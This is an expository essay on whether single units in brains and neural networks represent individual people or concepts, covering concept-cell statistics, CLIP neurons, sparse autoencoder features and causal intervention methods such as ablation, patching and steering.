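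If the estimates are right, the whole group of cells easily distinguishes Bill from Hillary Clinton, but a single cell may not. When a cell responded to two associated people, the strength of its response differed significantly in 14% of the pairs, compared with 20% for two pictures of the same person. The strength of one cell's response is therefore no better for telling Bill from Hillary than for telling two photographs of Bill apart. The timing of the responses differed more often between associated people than between pictures of one person, but it was still usually similar. The label "Bill Clinton" could therefore fit the group well even if it fits some of its cells poorly.

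### Visual similarity or learned association?

De Falco and colleagues found that when a cell responded to more than one person or place, these tended to be more closely associated than other pairs from the same session. They measured how closely two people were associated by counting web pages that mention both, adjusted for how often each appears alone. The chance that a cell responding to one picture would also respond to a second rose from about 1% for weakly associated pairs to about 4% for the most closely associated. Some of the associations were personal. For example, one cell responded to three of a patient's relatives and to two celebrities whom the patient connected with one of those relatives.

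But associated people often look alike. Aniston and Kudrow are both fair-haired actresses, and a cell might respond to both because their faces share features. *A human single-neuron dataset for face perception* (2022) reports that cells in the amygdala and hippocampus encode visually similar faces. *A neuronal code for object representation and memory in the human amygdala* (2025) extends the idea to objects, using recordings from 3,173 neurons. On this account, a cell responds to pictures that fall within its region of a space where things with similar visual features lie close together.

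De Falco and colleagues checked for visual similarity and found that association explained the paired responses better. But they compared the pictures pixel by pixel. Two photographs of similar faces can differ greatly in their pixels if the lighting or pose is different, so this check doesn't test a theory about more abstract features.

Arruda and Quian Quiroga reply to a 2025 study that applied the theory to faces. They object that the study showed each picture only once and counted weak responses, so many of the responses could be due to chance. They also find the regions oddly shaped, with weak responses inside them and strong ones outside. The cells that responded to a single person took 438 milliseconds to respond, which Arruda and Quian Quiroga consider too slow for visual perception and more typical of memory. They argue that even a good match between responses and visual features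 could be due to conceptual relations among the people shown.

The point about conceptual relations fits either explanation, because responses that match associations could also be due to features that the associates share. The delay is weaker evidence than it seems, because a cell involved in memory could still receive information about visual features. Arruda and Quian Quiroga's examples are more persuasive. One cell responded to the inside and outside of an aeroplane and to Leslie Nielsen, an actor in the film *Airplane!*, despite the lack of visual resemblance. Another responded to the actors Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren but not to Sylvester Stallone, although all three appeared in the *Rocky* films. However, selected examples can't show how common such cells are, and Quian Quiroga isn't a neutral judge because he helped to discover concept cells.

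Researchers can also create an association and see whether a cell's response changes. Kubska and Kamiński describe an experiment in which researchers found a cell that responded to one picture, such as Aniston's, and showed the patient a composite of her by the Eiffel Tower. After several viewings, the cell also responded to the tower. Aniston and the tower looked no more alike than before, so visual similarity can't explain the change. According to De Falco and colleagues, about 40% of the cells in that study showed the new association. They infer from their own figure of 4% that few such changes last.

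This experiment shows that association can change a response, but not that it explains every paired response. Some cells could depend on looks and others on experience. Researchers could separate the two explanations by showing pictures of strangers who resemble Aniston and of associates who look nothing like her.

The Eiffel Tower experiment also raises the disjunction problem. The cell might now represent "Aniston or the Eiffel Tower", or it might still represent Aniston and have acquired a useful link to the tower.

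### How many people went untested?

Suppose that a researcher shows a patient 100 people and a cell responds only to Aniston. It may still respond to other people whom the patient knows. Let *p* be the share of them who would activate it. If the 99 who didn't are a random sample, the chance of getting no response to any of them is

(1 − *p*)⁹⁹.

This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3%, so at 95% confidence the cell may respond to up to 3% of the rest, or 300 people in 10,000. If the researcher had no reason to expect a response to Aniston in particular, we should treat her as part of the random sample too, which raises the limit to about 4.7%.

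The figure of 300 people is an upper limit. A true grandmother cell would give the same result, and a cell that responds to 100 people in 10,000 would give it more than a third of the time. To lower the limit to ten in 10,000, the researcher would have to show pictures of about 3,000 people and get no further response. At six seconds each, this would take five hours, whereas the recording sessions in 2005 lasted about 30 minutes.

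In 2006, Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues combined 1,425 units from 34 sessions with 11 patients to obtain a tighter estimate in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*. They first treated every possible share of stimuli that a unit might respond to, from none to all, as equally likely, then updated these probabilities using the responses in each session. Their best estimate was that a unit responds to 0.54% of the things a person can recognise, with a 95% limit of 1.4%. An adult may recognise 10,000 to 30,000 things, so a typical cell would respond to 50 to 150 of them. A typical stimulus would activate about five million cells.

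The 1.4% limit is about half the limit for our single cell, but it applies to units in general, assuming they all respond to the same share of things. A particular cell could be much more or less selective.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a response. With a looser threshold, it was 1.2%, and the upper limit was 2.6%. Another reason for caution is that the model predicted about 16 responding units in a typical session, but the average was about eight. Some of the silent units may have had nothing to do with recognising people and objects, and when Waydo and colleagues excluded half of them, the estimate rose from 0.54% to 0.9%. On the other hand, electrodes miss many cells that rarely fire, and the researchers chose pictures that the patients knew well. Both would make cells seem less selective than they are.

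The recordings are still strong evidence against the strictest version of the grandmother cell. If each cell responded to just one of 10,000 things, researchers who recorded 42 units and showed 88 pictures per session would find a responsive unit only about once in three sessions. Quian Quiroga and colleagues made a similar argument in 2005: they found pictures that activated cells within a short session, which would have been unlikely if each cell responded to only one thing.

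In an artificial network, a researcher can test a unit's response to 3,000 people in minutes, so she can largely avoid small samples. Choosing whom to include is still difficult. If Aniston has 20 close associates among 10,000 people, a random sample of 99 will miss all of them about four times out of five. The researcher has to look for associates and lookalikes deliberately.

### Person neurons in CLIP

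In 2021 Goh and colleagues reported similar units in CLIP, a model OpenAI had trained to match internet pictures with their captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* compared these units with the Halle Berry cell. One unit responded to Spider-Man in photographs and drawings, but also to spiders and to pictures of the word "spider". It was highly invariant but didn't single out the character. The Halle Berry cell, in contrast, responded to the actress in her Catwoman costume but not to other Catwomen.

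Another unit responded to Donald Trump in photographs, caricatures and effigies. It responded more weakly to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, and to his slogans and campaign hats. Goh and colleagues collected about 650 pictures that activated the unit to different degrees and sorted them by hand. The unit responded most strongly to Trump himself, which supports the label "Donald Trump" over "Trump's political circle" if the strength of a response affects later processing.

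Räz (2023) notes in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* that Goh and colleagues found many units in CLIP that responded most strongly to one identifiable concept, but also polysemantic units, such as one that responded to both cats and cars.

CLIP's response to written words also led to mistakes. When Goh and colleagues stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. A unit's response to a person's name is good evidence that the unit isn't tied to a particular appearance, but the same invariance made CLIP treat the label as if it were the object.

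The units themselves may not have been wrong. The Halle Berry cell responded to her written name, but the patient presumably didn't think the words were the actress, so we could say the cell correctly indicated whom the words were about. Similarly, a unit for iPods might correctly indicate that a picture has something to do with iPods, and the error might come later, when the model has to name the object. CLIP was trained to match pictures with captions, and the caption of a picture that contains the word "iPod" probably mentions an iPod, so the unit's response may have been useful for that task.

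In *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP*, Hufe and colleagues (2025) located components in the later layers of CLIP's image network that pass on information about written words. Switching these components off made the model less likely to misclassify images because of text in them and barely affected its accuracy on ordinary pictures. A researcher could use the same method to test whether a person unit still responds to a face when the model can no longer process the written name.

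Researchers have studied SAE features as well as CLIP's own neurons. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues (2025) used a separate vision model to measure how similar the pictures that activate each unit are, giving more weight to pairs in which both pictures activated the unit strongly. SAE features generally scored higher than CLIP's neurons. Strengthening a feature also changed what LLaVA, a language model that receives CLIP's output, wrote about a picture.

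A high score shows that a unit responds to similar-looking pictures, but not that it responds to one person. A unit that responds to men in dark suits could score very well, while a unit like the Halle Berry cell could score worse because the photographs, drawing and name it responds to look so different. The score is therefore more useful for detecting units that mix unrelated things than for showing that a unit represents an individual.

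### Do these methods find concepts?

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, doubts that single units in artificial networks represent human concepts. For a unit to represent a concept, he requires that it be active when the concept applies, and that removing or changing it alter the concept's role in the network's predictions. These conditions resemble Harding's criteria of information and use. He thinks much of the published evidence is weak on the first condition and doesn't address the second.

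One method he criticises is activation maximisation, which generates an artificial picture that activates a unit as strongly as possible. The result depends on the starting image and the settings. For one unit, three attempts produced pictures resembling cat heads, the fronts of cars and the bodies of bees. People must then interpret these strange images, and they tend to find familiar concepts in them.

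He also criticises network dissection, which compares the part of a picture where a unit is active with the part people have marked as, say, an aeroplane. The score is the area where the two regions overlap divided by the total area they cover. A unit counted as a detector if it scored above 0.04. For two equally large regions, that score means only about 8% of each overlaps the other. Even the best examples scored no more than 0.3, which corresponds to 46%. In one network, 37 units counted as aeroplane detectors. Removing units reduced the network's performance on the affected class by about 8% on average, though by 50% in one case.

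Networks also don't seem to need selective units. Freiesleben cites experiments by Leavitt and Morcos, who added a term to the training objective that increased or decreased units' selectivity. Discouraging selectivity sometimes improved performance, and enforcing it made performance worse.

Räz makes a different objection, which applies even when a unit and a concept match closely. These methods define a concept by a set of examples, but the examples will also fit other concepts, as the Marie Curie passages did. The network may respond to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where we see an aeroplane. If researchers choose the best label from a fixed list, the right one may not be on it. For example, they could mislabel a unit that responds to both Donald Trump and the 2016 election campaign if the list includes "Donald Trump" but not the campaign.

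He is more hopeful than Freiesleben about what can be done. If methods with different weaknesses point to the same concept, we should be more confident in the label. Researchers could also build artificial datasets with labels for the intermediate concepts as well as the final classes. But agreement between methods can't show whether a unit represents Trump or his slogans if the two always occurred together in training, as with the mayor and the bridge collapse.

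These objections apply less to the hand-sorted pictures for the Trump unit, which are better evidence than a few strange images because they cover weak responses as well as strong ones. But the pictures mainly show what activates the unit, so they don't settle whether Freiesleben's second condition is met. His argument is also mostly about networks trained to classify labelled pictures, and he expects models that generate content to be better candidates for representing concepts.

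The second condition may be too strict if researchers apply it to one unit at a time. Waydo and colleagues estimate that a familiar face activates about five million cells, and nobody would expect a patient to stop recognising Jennifer Aniston after losing one of them. By Freiesleben's test, that cell wouldn't represent her, although the whole group might. Removing an aeroplane detector could have a small effect for the same reason, if the other 36 have much the same function.

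## One unit for several things, several units for one thing

A label needs a vehicle, the thing that does the representing, as well as a content, the thing represented. If 37 units in one network detect aeroplanes, or five million brain cells respond to one familiar face, it isn't obvious whether the content belongs to each unit or cell, or to the whole group. A single neuron can also respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore have to decide what the vehicle is before they can ask whether its label is right, and their choice can affect whether it seems to represent one thing or a disjunction ("A or B").

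### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A neuron that responds to both cats and cars seems to raise the disjunction problem, since its content could be "cat or car", or it could be a cat detector that makes mistakes about cars. Both readings assume that the neuron is a vehicle, which it may not be. Suppose a layer has two neurons. Cats raise the activation of both by the same amount, while cars raise the first and lower the second by that amount. The first neuron responds to both cats and cars, but the sum of the two activations responds only to cats, and the difference between them only to cars. If later layers use the sum and the difference, these two directions are the vehicles, and each has a simple content.

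That example has as many directions as neurons, but under superposition there are more directions than neurons. For example, a layer might consist of a single number that rises by 1 when a passage mentions Marie Curie and falls by 1 when it mentions a car. Later layers can treat positive values as Curie and negative values as cars. This fails only when a passage mentions both, because the two changes cancel out. If each appears independently in 1% of passages, both appear in one passage in 10,000.

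Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use a similar case in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, to show that the method of reading the number matters. A decoder that sets negative values to zero recovers both features almost perfectly if they are rare enough, while any purely linear decoder leaves at least half of the variation in each feature unexplained. They also point out that a polysemantic neuron doesn't prove superposition, since rotated directions like those for cats and cars also make neurons polysemantic.

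Two directions that overlap can interfere, so that activity along one looks like weak activity along the other. In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) argue that overlap alone is a poor measure of this interference. They measure it for two features in an SAE's dictionary by multiplying their overlap by how often they are active together and by the average product of their strengths when they are. Two features that overlap by 0.5 but are active together on only 0.1% of inputs, with an average product of 4, have an interference of 0.002. Two features that overlap by only 0.1 but are active together on 10% of inputs, with an average product of 1, have an interference of 0.01, five times as much. Texts about the Curies often mention both, so even a small overlap between their features could matter.

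### What a sparse autoencoder optimises

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe how an SAE looks for such directions. It takes the state of a layer, *x*, and computes a strength *f*ᵢ(*x*) for each feature, setting negative results to zero. It then approximates the state as

*x̂* = *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*)*d*ᵢ,

where *d*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i* and *b* is a fixed list of numbers. Training adjusts the SAE to minimise the average of

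|*x* − *x̂*|² + *λ* Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*)|*d*ᵢ|.

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is a penalty on active features, and *λ* sets its weight. The penalty includes the length of each direction, |*d*ᵢ|, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by making the strengths small and the directions long. Neither term depends on what later layers do with the state, or on whether a feature matches a person or concept.

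This objective can merge two people into one feature. Suppose the model has perpendicular directions of length 1 for Marie and Pierre Curie, and a passage that mentions both produces the sum of the two. An SAE with a separate feature for each person incurs a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, in units of *λ*. An SAE with one feature for the couple, pointing halfway between them, can reconstruct the same state with a strength of √2 and a penalty of only 1.41. If the dictionary also has features for Marie and Pierre individually, these stay inactive whenever the couple appear together.

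A small dictionary encourages merging for another reason. Suppose it has room for only one feature, and nine in ten passages mention both Curies while the rest mention only Marie. A feature for the couple leaves an average squared error of 0.05, compared with 0.9 for a feature for Marie alone. Researchers call this merging "hedging". Shi and colleagues note that hedging is a mistake only if the model itself represents the two people separately.

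The penalty can also split one person across features by context. Every passage about Marie Curie's radium research is also about Marie Curie, so a feature that combines her direction with one for radium research again reduces the penalty on those passages from 2 to 1.41. The objective therefore favours a "Marie Curie" feature that is active on passages about her childhood and wartime work but not on those about radium.

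### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known SAE feature comes from a May 2024 study in which Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained three SAEs on the model's middle layer, the largest with about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

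One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. To test how specific it was, the researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the feature's label fitted about 1,000 examples on which it was active. The scale ran from 0 (irrelevant to the text) to 3 (a clean fit with the highlighted words). The label fitted the examples with strong activations well, but the feature also responded more weakly to other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges.

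Recall was harder to measure, because nobody had an unbiased collection of texts about the bridge. As a basic check, the researchers used the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. On average, the feature was the most active one in every example. When they set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the label fits only the strongest activations. The median text that activated the feature was rated 0. In the original paper, Templeton and colleagues had already argued that large activations affect the model's behaviour most and that very weak ones probably mean little. They had also suggested that an activation's strength might reflect the model's confidence or how central the bridge is to the passage, or that weak activations might come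 from interference or a slightly inaccurate label. These explanations differ on what the feature represents. For example, weak activity on a passage about Alcatraz is correct if a weak activation means "something related to the bridge", but noise if it comes from interference.

### Features that are inactive when they should be active

A few months later, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, showed that a feature with a convincing label can fail to respond to clear examples. They first trained SAEs on artificial data made from four known directions. The SAE recovered all four when the directions occurred independently. The researchers then made one direction occur only when another, more common one was also present. This produced what they called absorption, in which the feature for the common direction became inactive whenever the rarer direction was present,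 and the feature for the rarer direction pointed partly along the common one.

They looked for the same effect in Gemma 2 2B by testing what it represents about the first letters of words, where the right answer is always clear. One feature seemed to mean "starts with S" and had an F1 score of 0.81. But it was inactive on the word "short", although the model could identify the word's first letter. A feature for the word "short" was active instead. It was only about a fifth as aligned as the main feature with the direction that a probe had found for words starting with S, but it was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount.

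Removing the "short" feature greatly reduced the model's preference for the letter S. When the researchers first took out the part of the feature that pointed along the probe's direction, removing the rest had no significant effect. So the model had the right information about "short", and the gap was in how the SAE represented it. Someone who read only the strongest examples of the "starts with S" feature would miss this gap, because those examples would all fit the label.

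Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser ones. According to Shi and colleagues, average absorption rates reached about 35% of the words that the probe classified correctly. These rates depend on thresholds that the researchers set by hand, and they were measured only on spelling, so we can't assume that features for people have gaps as often.

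Splitting is less misleading when the parts are easy to recognise. One SAE had one feature for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a small one. But a split doesn't show that the model makes the same distinction. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with only two clusters. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed features scored better on the SAE objective than the best dictionary of two.

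### Is there one correct set of features?

If SAE features were the model's own units, SAEs that differed only in their size or random starting values should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained from different random seeds learn different features. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* compares SAEs of different sizes, though more roughly. Of 22 safety-related features that Anthropic listed for its smallest SAE, only seven had a counterpart in the list for the largest. But Anthropic's lists may have been incomplete, so some of the other 15 may also have had counterparts.

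Leask and colleagues (2025) argued that SAEs don't find "canonical" units, which they defined as unique, complete and atomic. Shi and colleagues summarise their evidence. Adding features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one reduced the smaller one's reconstruction error by about 10%, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. To test whether features were atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of 49,152 features from GPT-2. The second SAE had only 2,304 entries, with about four active per feature, and explained 55% of the variance in those directions.

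Chanin and colleagues cite related work in which an "Einstein" feature broke down into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". These parts would fit the German physicist Paul Ewald equally well, so on their own they describe a type of person, not an individual. But the second SAE left 45% of the variance unexplained, which could include something specific to Einstein. Shi and colleagues also note that the test decomposed the features' directions but did not show that the model combines the parts this way.

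Seeds don't always matter so much. When Leask and colleagues trained two small dictionaries of 3,072 features with different seeds, 94% of the features in one had a close match in the other. According to the survey, Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that the features that recur across seeds carry most of the information useful for prediction. The others mostly respond to rare surface patterns, but they lie in small subspaces that do recur. Two SAEs can thus have different axes for the same plane, in which case the plane is a better candidate for the vehicle than either set of axes.

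A good score for a feature's description doesn't show that the feature belongs to the model. In an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues (2026), also covered in the survey, ordinary SAEs scored 0.90 on a test of automatically written descriptions, compared with 0.87 for SAEs whose dictionary directions stayed at their random starting values.

### Atoms and curved shapes

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend the idea that models have basic units. They prove that if a model's states are sparse sums of "atomic" features, and the SAEs allow a suitable number of active features, larger SAEs should recover more of these atoms, starting with the most common. They compare a small SAE dictionary to a tiny vocabulary. Someone who always sees a tree beside a pavement might invent one word for the pair, but would need separate words to describe a tree on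 its own.

Tests of whether features recur across sparse autoencoders (SAEs) used two embedding models, which turn whole texts into lists of numbers, and SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the feature directions in SAEs of size 4,096 had a close match in all five larger sizes. Between 26% and 59% of features matched when the training data came from different collections of text, compared with at most 15% for a standard method that looks for the directions of greatest variation.

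Larger SAEs also separated some mixed features. One feature in a small SAE responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films, but the largest SAE had a separate feature for each. The largest SAE also had features for "music", "jazz" and the saxophonist John Coltrane, so it could represent an individual as well as the broader categories.

Peng and colleagues found a general feature that disappeared as dictionaries grew and then returned in still larger ones. It no longer disappeared when they allowed the smaller SAEs as many active features per text as the largest. This suggests that too strict a limit on active features causes some splitting. Their results make it harder to dismiss SAE features as accidents of training. But common features were more likely to recur, so a feature for a person few texts mention is less likely to be stable. The theory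 also can't separate two atoms that always occur together, such as the small-town mayor and the bridge collapse.

Some concepts may not correspond to single directions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) that Llama 3.1 8B arranges days, years, colours and temperatures along curved shapes, or manifolds. Moving the model's state smoothly along such a shape, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, changed its output smoothly. All five kinds of SAE they tested split each shape among many features, each covering a small region with some overlap, rather than capturing the whole shape with a few. Among the features for years, most SAEs had some that responded to a particular last digit and others that responded to a decade.

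This could explain why features vary between seeds, since there are many ways to divide a curve into pieces. It also means that a label such as "1903" may describe one piece of a larger representation. The consequences for "Marie Curie" are less obvious, because people don't lie on a continuous scale as years do.

### Separating known concepts

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether features that look separate can also be changed separately. They used grammatical rules to generate 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing. Each had known labels for voice (active or passive), tense (past or present), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They repeated some training sentences to control how strongly two labels, such as "science" and "positive", were correlated. They studied Pythia-70M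 and Gemma 2 2B with several kinds of SAE, and trained probes for comparison.

Most sparse autoencoder (SAE) features appeared useful for predicting only one concept, so they seemed to separate the concepts well. But each concept was spread across many features, and a classifier generally needed about ten of them to reach its best performance. Probes identified the concepts better than SAEs did, except when two concepts were almost perfectly correlated in the training data.

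They then steered the model. For each label, they chose the feature whose activity correlated with it most closely and set that feature to five times its maximum. Probes on the model's final layer measured how much this changed the log-odds of every label. The selectivity of a feature was

the size of the change in its own label ÷ the total size of the changes in the labels of other concepts.

Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the kind of SAE and the correlation in the training data. At 0.25, the unintended changes add up to four times the intended one, but they are spread over several labels. For example, steering towards "science" can affect seven labels for voice, tense and sentiment, so each would change on average by a little over half as much as "science". That is still a large side effect for a feature that seemed to respond to only one concept.

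To test whether the features interfere with each other, Mueller and colleagues steered two at once and compared the result with the sum of their separate effects. The sums predicted at least 98% of the variation in the combined effects, so the features hardly interacted, and the side effects came from each feature on its own. The researchers conclude that neither a good correlation with one concept nor a lack of interaction shows that steering a feature will change only that concept.

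The sentences were simpler than ordinary text, and steering at five times the maximum may have effects that the features never have in normal use. The results still matter for theories of content. On Neander's theory, a state's content depends on what produces it, so a feature that responds only to scientific text could represent science. On Millikan's, content depends on how later stages use the state, so the side effects might count against such a narrow label, but only if they also occur at normal strengths.

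### The strong feature hypothesis

Some interpretability research relies on what critics call the strong feature hypothesis, which holds that everything a model represents corresponds to a direction with a single understandable meaning. If so, a long enough list of these directions, or features, would describe the model completely. Few researchers defend the hypothesis outright, but a plan to make a model safe by checking all its features would depend on something like it.

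Critics doubt that there is a single correct list of features to find. Suppose a model can combine any of three scientists with any of three topics. Six features, one for each scientist and each topic, are enough to describe every combination. But a larger dictionary could have nine, one for each pair, and an even larger one could have a feature for every passage. A longer list isn't necessarily a better description. Some states may also make sense only as steps in a calculation, like a counter that records how many times a program has repeated an instruction. Reading the texts that activate such a state might never reveal its role.

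A deeper objection draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that knowledge can be tacit. A chess program can move its knights correctly without any internal state that represents the rule for moving them. If using a rule always required representing it internally, the program would also need a rule for using that representation, and so on without end. Similarly, a model could answer questions about Marie Curie using many small associations, none of which represents her. The stable features that Peng and colleagues found count against the view that all features are arbitrary, but they don't show that a model has a feature for everything it can do.

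However, a unit can have a definite content even if no complete list exists. According to the causal and functional theories, a state's content depends on what it responds to, how the system uses it and how it came to have that role. These theories don't require the state to be the only one with its content, or to respond every time it should. A "Marie Curie" unit that misses passages about radium could still represent her when it is active, and could misrepresent a passage about Pierre by activating on it.

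This reply applies only if the model itself uses the unit. The boundaries of an SAE feature may come from the sparsity penalty and may make no difference to later layers. In the case of "short", the model's answer depended on the direction for words starting with S, which the SAE had split between two features. That direction is a better candidate for the vehicle than the feature labelled "starts with S".

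## What changing a unit shows, and what editing a fact assumes

A unit can match a person closely even if the rest of the model doesn't use it. To find out whether it does, researchers change the unit's activation while the model is running and see how the output changes. They use the result to support the unit's label. Developers also make permanent changes, for example to correct a fact or remove a person from a model, and they often rely on labels to decide what to change.

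### Ablation, patching and steering

Let *a* be the state of a layer, *v* a unit's direction, with length 1, and *p* the strength of the state along that direction. Researchers make three main kinds of change:

- Ablation removes the unit's contribution, which leaves *a* − *pv*.
- Patching gives the unit the strength *p*′ that it had on another input, which produces *a* + (*p*′ − *p*)*v*.
- Steering adds an amount *α* that the researcher chooses, which produces *a* + *αv*.

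A researcher can run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and record some of its activations. She then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces the corresponding activations with the recorded ones. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the activations she moved were enough to change the answer.

Ablation tests whether the model needs the unit to produce some output, although a backup mechanism can preserve the output even when the model normally uses the unit. Patching tests whether replacing the unit's activation on one input with its activation on another is enough to change the output. Steering tests only whether adding the direction to the model's activations can change the output, sometimes at strengths that never occur in normal use.

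### A neuron for Barack Obama

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for single neurons through which a language model reaches its knowledge of one person or place. They chose 200 well-known people, cities and countries and wrote varied prompts about each, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They recorded every neuron at the last token of the name and compared its activation with its usual level on 399 unrelated prompts. For each name they then selected the neuron with the highest value of

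(mean activation)² ÷ standard deviation,

which favours neurons that are both strongly and steadily active. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, 99% of the selected neurons were in the first six of 28 layers.

So far this is only a correlation. When the researchers multiplied the activation of the Obama neuron by −3, the model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1 to 0.123, while its score for Donald Trump fell only to 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 had a similarly specific effect.

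They also tested whether activating a neuron could stand in for a name. In the question "Who is the spouse of X?", they replaced the activations at X with the average for many people and places, then activated the Obama neuron at that position. They ran this kind of test on 109 questions that the model could answer when it saw the real name. With the matching neuron, the start of a right answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens in 63.3% of cases, compared with 1.8% with another entity's neuron or with the average alone.

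The comparison with other neurons rules out the possibility that any strong intervention makes the model produce facts. The selection procedure also picked the same neuron for most misspellings and variants of Obama's name, which is evidence against labelling it "the string Obama". But the effects were weaker in the other six models that the researchers tested. Multiplying a neuron's activity by −3 also reverses it instead of just removing it, and the researchers tuned the strength separately for each entity when they activated the neurons. Trump is also a fairly easy comparison, whereas Michelle Obama would be harder because she shares Barack Obama's surname and appears in many of the same texts.

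### What a changed answer leaves open

Suppose that ablating the hypothetical Marie Curie unit makes "Warsaw" less likely after "Marie Curie was born in". This shows that the model's answer depends on the unit, which we could not have learned from correlations alone. But ablating a unit for Poland would also make "Warsaw" less likely, and so would ablating a unit for the string "Curie", if the model uses the string to look up facts about her.

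Steering has the same problem. Strengthening a unit for radioactivity could make the model more likely to complete "My favourite scientist is" with "Marie Curie", since texts about radioactivity often mention her. A unit for a correlated concept can therefore shift the output in the direction expected of a unit for Marie Curie.

Researchers can separate these units by looking at more outputs. Ablating the unit for Poland should also affect answers about Chopin's birthplace, ablating the string unit should affect answers about Pierre, and ablating the radioactivity unit should affect answers about Becquerel. This works only for the rival labels that somebody has thought of. The distality problem also remains, because a chain of states connects the tokens of Marie Curie's name to the answer "Warsaw", and changing almost any of them could change the answer. Researchers can use interventions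 to exclude a unit that the model doesn't use, but not to determine which state in the chain represents the woman and which represents her name.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, set out these limits using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between three kinds of causal question. Take a model that refuses harmful requests. A researcher can ask whether some activation goes along with refusals, whether changing it changes how often the model refuses, or whether changing it would have produced a refusal on a particular prompt where the model complied. Evidence for a weaker claim doesn't support a stronger one. A successful patch shows that one set of activations is sufficient to change the behaviour, but other sets may be sufficient too, so the patch doesn't identify a unique mechanism. Successful steering gives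 the researcher a "control handle", in the paper's words, but doesn't show that the model has an internal variable for the concept.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers to see how often such papers blur these differences. About half used wording, such as "encodes", that could suggest more than the evidence supported. This figure depends on how the annotators interpreted ordinary verbs. Joshi and colleagues attribute the pattern to unsettled terminology, not to unreliable findings.

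Their caution about single prompts seems reasonable. A researcher can rerun a model on exactly the same prompt with one activation changed, which nobody can do with a person or an economy, but she still has to decide what else to hold constant. If a backup mechanism restores the answer after she ablates a unit, the unit looks unnecessary, but it looks necessary if she also freezes the backup.

Researchers who favour pragmatic interpretability raise a different objection. They would judge a method by whether it works on well-chosen practical tasks, whatever it reveals about the model's internals. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a task carries over to new situations only if the task rules out explanations that would succeed there and fail elsewhere. For instance, if every test question about Marie Curie uses her surname, a unit that represents the string "Curie" rather than the person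 will pass them all.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses*, found that even a change in the right direction can leave out the specific fact. In one example, they replaced the software name SLIB with JDeveloper, which is developed by Oracle and written in Java. They recorded how the replacement changed the model's activations halfway through the network on a question about the software's programming language. They added this change to the activations on a question about something else, such as the developer. They measured how far this moved the model between the answers "Oracle Corporation" and "Java", and compared the result with the effect of changing the name in that second question.

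A real change of name should pull the question about the developer towards "Oracle Corporation" and the question about the language towards "Java". Chen and colleagues separate this from any shift that both questions share. Let *δ*₁ be the developer question's shift towards "Oracle Corporation" and *δ*₂ the language question's shift towards "Java". The part specific to each question is

*s* = (*δ*₁ + *δ*₂)/2,

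and the shared part is

*h* = (*δ*₁ − *δ*₂)/2.

If *δ*₁ is 3 and *δ*₂ is −1, the answers to both questions have moved towards "Oracle Corporation". The shared part is 2 and the specific part is only 1.

Compared with predicting no change, the transferred activations reduced the error by 45% in a small Qwen model and 49% in a small Llama model. But they mostly reproduced the shared part of the shift, and in the Llama model the error in the specific part rose by 11.4%. Some tests on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did reproduce part of the specific shift. Still, a researcher who looked only at the developer question would see the model move towards "Oracle Corporation" and might conclude that she had transferred the identity of JDeveloper, when she might only have made the model favour Oracle whatever the question.

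### A direction that works only when somebody patches it

Patching can also succeed through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number *x*, turns it into three activations (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs

0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃,

which equals *x*. The third activation carries the number to the output. The first also equals *x*, but the network ignores it, so Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so they call it dormant.

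The direction halfway between the first two is (1, 1, 0)/√2. Patching along it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output we would expect if the direction stored the number, but the patch produced it by using the difference between the two inputs in the disconnected activation to change the dormant one.

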